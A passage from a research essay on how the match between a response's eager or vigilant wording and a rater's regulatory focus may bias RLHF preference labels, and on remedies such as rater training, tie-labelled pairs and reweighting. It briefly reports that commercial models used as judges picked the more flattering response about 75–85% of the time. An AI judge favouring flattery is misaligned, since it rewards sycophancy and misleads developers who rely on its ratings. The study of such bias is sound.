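The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be a precise estimate of $b$ close to zero. A non-significant result from 50 raters would be very weak evidence. If there is no effect, a study with about 1,100 independent judgments per group has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a matched win rate of 53% or more.

The study should also include pairs of poor answers and analyse them separately. The engagement account predicts opposite effects for good and poor answers, which could cancel out if the pairs were pooled. A value near zero for each kind of answer would count against both this account and the simpler one in which fit raises every score.

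Some results that look positive would also count against regulatory fit. If promotion-focused and prevention-focused raters preferred vigilant answers equally, the developer would have found a bias toward vigilant wording that both groups share. If $b$ fell to zero after the researchers removed pairs that the judges had doubted, differences in content would be the more likely explanation. If measured focus predicted raters' choices but successfully inducing a focus did not change them, the cause would probably be some other difference between cautious and ambitious people, although a lasting focus could have effects that a brief task can't reproduce.

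## Ways to reduce the effect when collecting feedback

Nobody appears to have tried to remove framing fit from preference labels, so the evidence for each remedy comes from a related problem. The remedies cost money, and any that remove every influence of wording also remove useful information from the data, because wording that suits a reader can make an answer better.

### Asking raters different questions

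In the experiments with mugs and persuasive messages, asking people how right they felt removed the effect of fit on their judgements. A developer could ask raters the same thing before each batch of comparisons, which would take a few seconds.

The risk is that raters will overcorrect, and the persuasion experiment gave some evidence of this. Raters who start to distrust the feeling might mark matched answers down, which would make $\Delta$ negative instead of zero. Participants in those experiments also answered the question only once, and a rater who sees it several times a day may soon stop thinking about it. A developer should therefore test the question on matched pairs first, without showing it to half the raters.

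Developers can also collect separate scores for accuracy, completeness and wording. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions. It distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide evidence, and those who have the authority to decide. A rater can only provide evidence on whether a weekly backup protects someone's files, because that is a question of fact. How a user likes to be addressed is closer to something the user has the authority to decide. With separate scores, a developer can train mainly on accuracy and choose how much weight to give wording.

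Raters who are asked about each quality separately may still not judge them separately, however. Ratings of persuasiveness and liking were nearly inseparable in the Australian climate study. Even judgements of fact can depend on how assertive an answer sounds, so an accuracy score will probably still reflect some framing fit.

Asking for reasons helps more if the request is specific, because raters may not realise that fit influenced them. If the form asks for a claim that appears in one backup answer but not the other, the rater won't find one and can record a tie if the form allows it. This slows each comparison. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, so a developer might ask for reasons only when the two answers are close.

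### Training raters and rewording the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn to give preferences in the form that a training algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. A person can judge a path by the points collected along it, or by its regret, which is how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones.

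The researchers taught one group to judge by points and another to judge by regret, using worked examples and practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, each trained group's choices followed its standard more closely than those of an untrained group ($p < 0.01$). When other participants learned a standard on the delivery task and then judged paths in a different game, the points standard carried over but the regret standard did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more trouble focusing. They also note that untrained people already tended to judge by regret, which left less room for improvement.

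Changing only the question had a weaker effect. With nine people in each group, asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards the points standard ($p < 0.05$). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question intended to encourage one standard significantly moved choices towards another.

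To apply this to framing fit, a developer could have raters practise on pairs like the backup answers and tell them afterwards that the two give the same advice. The grid experiments suggest that such training would work better than a new question. But the experiments were small, and the researchers knew the exact value of every path, whereas nobody knows the exact value of a chatbot's answer. Raters who learn to ignore framing might also become worse at noticing when it misleads.

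Rewording a question to direct raters' attention to accuracy could also shift their regulatory focus unintentionally. For example, asking which answer has fewer mistakes might induce a prevention focus in every rater. Asking which answer is more accurate and complete seems safer. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse RLHF partly as a kind of survey, call for far stronger standards of transparency. If developers published the exact questions and guidelines they give raters, outsiders could check them for this problem.

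### Rewriting both responses in one framing

A developer could hide matched wording from raters so that they can't favour it. A language model would rewrite both responses in neutral terms, raters would compare the rewrites, and the developer would attach the resulting label to the original responses. The two backup answers would become almost identical, so raters would easily see that neither is better.

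*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates how much such rewriting can remove. Its prompts were designed to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence of peer review. They remove hedges and emphatic adjectives, and a stricter version also removes recommendations. In one example, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) becomes a statement that the reviewed paper has none. Applied to "Copy your files to an external drive every week", the same treatment would remove the advice the user asked for. Removing hedges could be worse, because "may" in a medical answer can distinguish a possible side effect from a certain one.

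A gentler method is to state both the gain and the loss. For example, the answer about the heart drug could give the number of people who stay well and the number who have a heart attack. In Zhang and colleagues' study, stating both probabilities made models' recommendations much more stable, but nobody has tested whether it also stabilizes raters' scores.

Any rewriting hides faults in the original. If a confusing response is rewritten clearly, its rating will be too high. Neutral rewrites are therefore better suited to a separate accuracy score than to a response's only rating.

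### Pay, instructions and the mix of raters

The same pay can be described as a bonus for good work or a penalty for bad work. *Performance incentives and means* reports that people with stronger ideals, a sign of promotion focus, did better on anagrams when a payment was framed as a possible gain, while people with a stronger sense of duty did better when it was framed as a possible loss. The effect of the wording can therefore depend on a person's chronic focus, at least in puzzles.

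Employers have had some reason to prefer penalties to bonuses. De Quidt (2014), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, ran an experiment with 1,450 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The task was to type out distorted strings of text. Workers were 25% more likely to accept a contract worded as a penalty than an equivalent one worded as a bonus, and those on penalty contracts were 0.2 standard deviations more accurate.

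Later results are less favourable. De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2016) found no detectable difference in effort between the two kinds of contract. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned some of 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses in advance and return them if they missed their targets. The estimates were imprecise but strongly suggested that this did harm. The review *Employee incentives* adds that workers see penalty contracts as more unfair and controlling, and that these contracts may reduce effort on anything they don't cover. That is a serious drawback for rating work, because a contract can penalise disagreement with a reference label but can't easily penalise careless reading.

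None of these studies tested whether wording pay as a bonus or a penalty changes which of two differently worded answers a worker prefers. But the case for penalties is weak, so a developer loses little by paying a flat rate. A developer who wants to pay for performance could randomly give half the raters a bonus contract and half an equivalent penalty contract, and word the guidelines to match. If the two contracts have equal and opposite effects on raters' focus, those effects cancel in the pooled labels. Comparing the two halves would also show whether the wording of pay influences the labels.

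Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking whether raters agree doesn't remove a bias when shared working conditions push them all in the same direction. If a penalty rule made everyone more vigilant, agreement might even rise, so ordinary quality control won't detect the problem. They also suggest that strain from labelling harmful content could carry over when the same workers go on to rank answers, so developers should record what raters were doing beforehand.

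Balancing the pool deals with chronic focus. If 70% of raters have a prevention focus, the developer can recruit more promotion-focused raters or give their labels more weight. Weighting the two groups equally would make 1,000 labels about as informative as 840 unweighted ones. Misclassification by the questionnaire is a bigger problem. If it classifies 80% of each group correctly, the weighted pool is still effectively 64% prevention-focused, so weighting removes only about a third of the imbalance.

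Balancing the pool of raters also doesn't help personalised reward models, which learn each user's taste separately. It requires developers to keep psychological profiles of their raters, and if most users have a prevention focus, a balanced pool will represent them less well.

Screening out inconsistent raters can alter a dataset considerably, but it wouldn't remove a rater who prefers the vigilant answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

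### Training the reward model on ties

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and teach the reward model that framing doesn't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, from Google DeepMind, adds pairs labelled as ties to the training data. For a pair whose rewards differ by $d$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

This is smallest when $d = 0$. A tie has the same effect as two half-weight labels, one for each response. Suppose 60% of the ordinary labels on pairs like the backup answers favour vigilant wording. Adding an equal number of ties would lower the learned preference to 55%, and adding nine times as many would lower it to 51%. Fewer might be enough in practice, because ordinary data contains few pairs that differ so cleanly. In the earlier experiment on lists, a small number of constructed pairs created a strong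 bias, so a small number might also be enough to remove one.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. Ties account for only part of this gain, because the method also adds pairs in which one answer is better on a specific attribute, but using both worked better than using those pairs alone. The reward model also outperformed its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing. With some base models, the method scored about three points lower than a rival method on the hardest chat questions.

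Most of these ties came from attaching two answers to an unrelated question. For example, the two backup answers are equally useless as replies to a question about baking bread. This method avoids the risk that rewriting will change an answer's content, but the reward model might learn only that irrelevant answers are equally bad. Using ties between eager and vigilant answers to the same question, checked by judges as in the proposed rating experiment, would be a more direct way to teach it to ignore framing.

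Some other methods train the reward model to penalise a feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added training pairs in which the response with more flattery, jargon or another unwanted feature always loses. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first looks for a reward model's superficial preferences, then trains against them in much the same way. Penalising a feature makes sense for flattery, but training a reward model to penalise eager answers would teach it to prefer vigilant ones.

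A developer can also correct a reward model without writing new training pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of each existing pair and gained 14.2 percentage points on questions where style favours the wrong answer, though performance fell on a set of safety questions. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted internal features of trained reward models and gained 7.3 points on the same kind of question. To use either method against framing fit, a developer would need test questions where framing favours the wrong answer. The pairs with a deliberate error in the proposed experiment would supply them.

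A model trained with ties between responses can still learn to match its wording to the user's mood. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead equalises expected rewards across pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic details. A developer could try the same with worried and ambitious versions of a question. The method also involves labelling whether each detail changes what a correct answer requires. A similar check would be essential here, because a worried user sometimes needs different advice.

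### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change how much the reward model learns from each choice. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter, $\beta$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

When $\beta$ is 1, a response with a one-point higher reward wins 73% of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it wins 52% of the time, so the choice is nearly a coin toss and reveals little about the rewards. Developers usually give every comparison the same $\beta$. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each one:

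$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ passes $\theta$. For example, with $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with $D = 0.2$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with $D = 0.8$ gets 0.05.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to expose known biases. In a famous example, people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated the labels, marking the biased answer as better than the correct one three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6% of the time after training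 with a variable $\beta$.

How well the method works depends on how accurately the judging model recognises each bias. Where its accuracy was above 85%, the variable $\beta$ improved results by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed one. For the four biases where its accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

Framing fit would be much harder to recognise. A judge given only the text can't tell which answer matches the rater's focus. Even if it could, giving less weight only to matched choices might reverse the bias. Suppose 60 of 100 prevention-focused raters choose the vigilant backup answer. If each of those choices counts as a quarter of a vote, they add up to 15, against 40 for the eager answer. A weight of two-thirds would balance them, but choosing it requires knowing the size of the effect in advance.

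Horter and colleagues have a good reason to reduce the weight of only the biased choices, because a person who resists the bank teller fallacy has chosen the right answer and that choice should count fully. But a prevention-focused rater who picks the eager backup answer hasn't identified a better answer, since the two are equally good.

A developer can avoid the reversal by reducing the weight of the whole comparison, whichever answer wins. The developer should reduce that weight directly in training rather than lower $\beta$, because halving $\beta$ for every comparison of a pair doubles the reward gap needed to explain the same 60–40 split.

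Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they allow it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defense is weaker for framing fit, which may partly reflect what users really want.

### Checkable criteria and model judges

A checklist can replace part of a rating. For the backup question, raters might check whether the answer recommends a second copy in another place and a schedule for updating it. Both answers pass, no matter who checks them. Checklists work best where there are facts or tests to check against, as in arithmetic and programming. It is harder to use them to judge tact or the quality of an explanation, and they leave out whatever their writer didn't think of.

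Developers can also use language models as judges, but models are sensitive to framing too. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on dilemmas about medicine, law, morality and personal obligations. Describing the same facts differently changed the models' decisions 28.6% of the time on average. Descriptions that emphasised different values had the clearest effect, changing 36–47% of decisions, depending on the model. Ordinary paraphrases changed 18–22%, so some of the effect was general instability. The simple fixes tested, including changes to the prompt, made the models more sensitive. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models and found that a model could answer most individual questions correctly but seldom be right across every phrasing of the same question.

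Those models were making decisions or answering questions, not rating responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models as judges of responses. The commercial models they tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Current models may do better.

A model judge could make the problem worse, because a single judge could repeat the same preference in every label, while framing fit partly cancels among people who differ in focus. But a judge is easy to test, because the developer can show it thousands of matched pairs without a questionnaire. The developer could also have it score an eager and a vigilant version of each response and average the two scores, at roughly twice the cost. *JANUS* (2026) uses a model to score whether a sentence's wording makes an institution's goal look better or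 worse than a neutral statement of the same fact would. A similar tool might help find eager and vigilant sentences in existing data, once people had checked its accuracy.

### Which remedies to adopt

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Useful signal it might remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask raters how right they feel | Removed the effect of fit in laboratory experiments | A few seconds per batch, and a risk of overcorrection | Confidence in sound judgements |
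| Separate scores and specific reasons | Indirect, and scores may still move together | Slower comparisons | Little, if wording keeps its own score |
| Train raters | Clear effects in small experiments with a simple game | Training time and fatigue | The ability to notice misleading wording |
| Reword the question | Small effects, one of them unintended | A pilot study | Anything the new question leaves out |
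| Rewrite responses neutrally | None for framing fit | Rewriting and checking every response | Tone, clarity and expressions of uncertainty |
| Neutral or randomised pay and instructions | Pay framing interacts with focus in puzzles | Very little | Probably none |
| Balance the pool | Calculation only | Questionnaires, privacy and some statistical precision | The tastes of a real majority |
| Train on ties | Good for other surface features | Writing and checking pairs | Cases where one framing helps users |
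| Give suspect comparisons less weight | Strong, but with simulated labels and known right answers | A model's judgement of every comparison | Sound choices that look biased |
| Checkable criteria | Strongest where facts can be verified | Writing the criteria | Tact and quality of explanation |
| Model judges | Mixed, since models are also sensitive to framing | Testing the judge | Human reactions the judge doesn't share |

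Several of these methods are worth adopting even if framing fit proves negligible. Flat pay avoids the drawbacks of penalties, and randomised wording would reveal other effects of working conditions. Separate accuracy scores and checkable criteria would help raters of either focus catch errors they might miss in assertive answers. Allowing ties would also reduce the effect of a preference for eager or vigilant wording that all raters share, which balancing the rater pool can't do.

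Developers should wait until an experiment has found the effect in real labels before they balance the rater pool by questionnaire, ask raters how right they feel, or give less weight to matched choices. Each of these measures could introduce a new error, and a developer who doesn't know the size of the effect can't tell whether the correction is too large.
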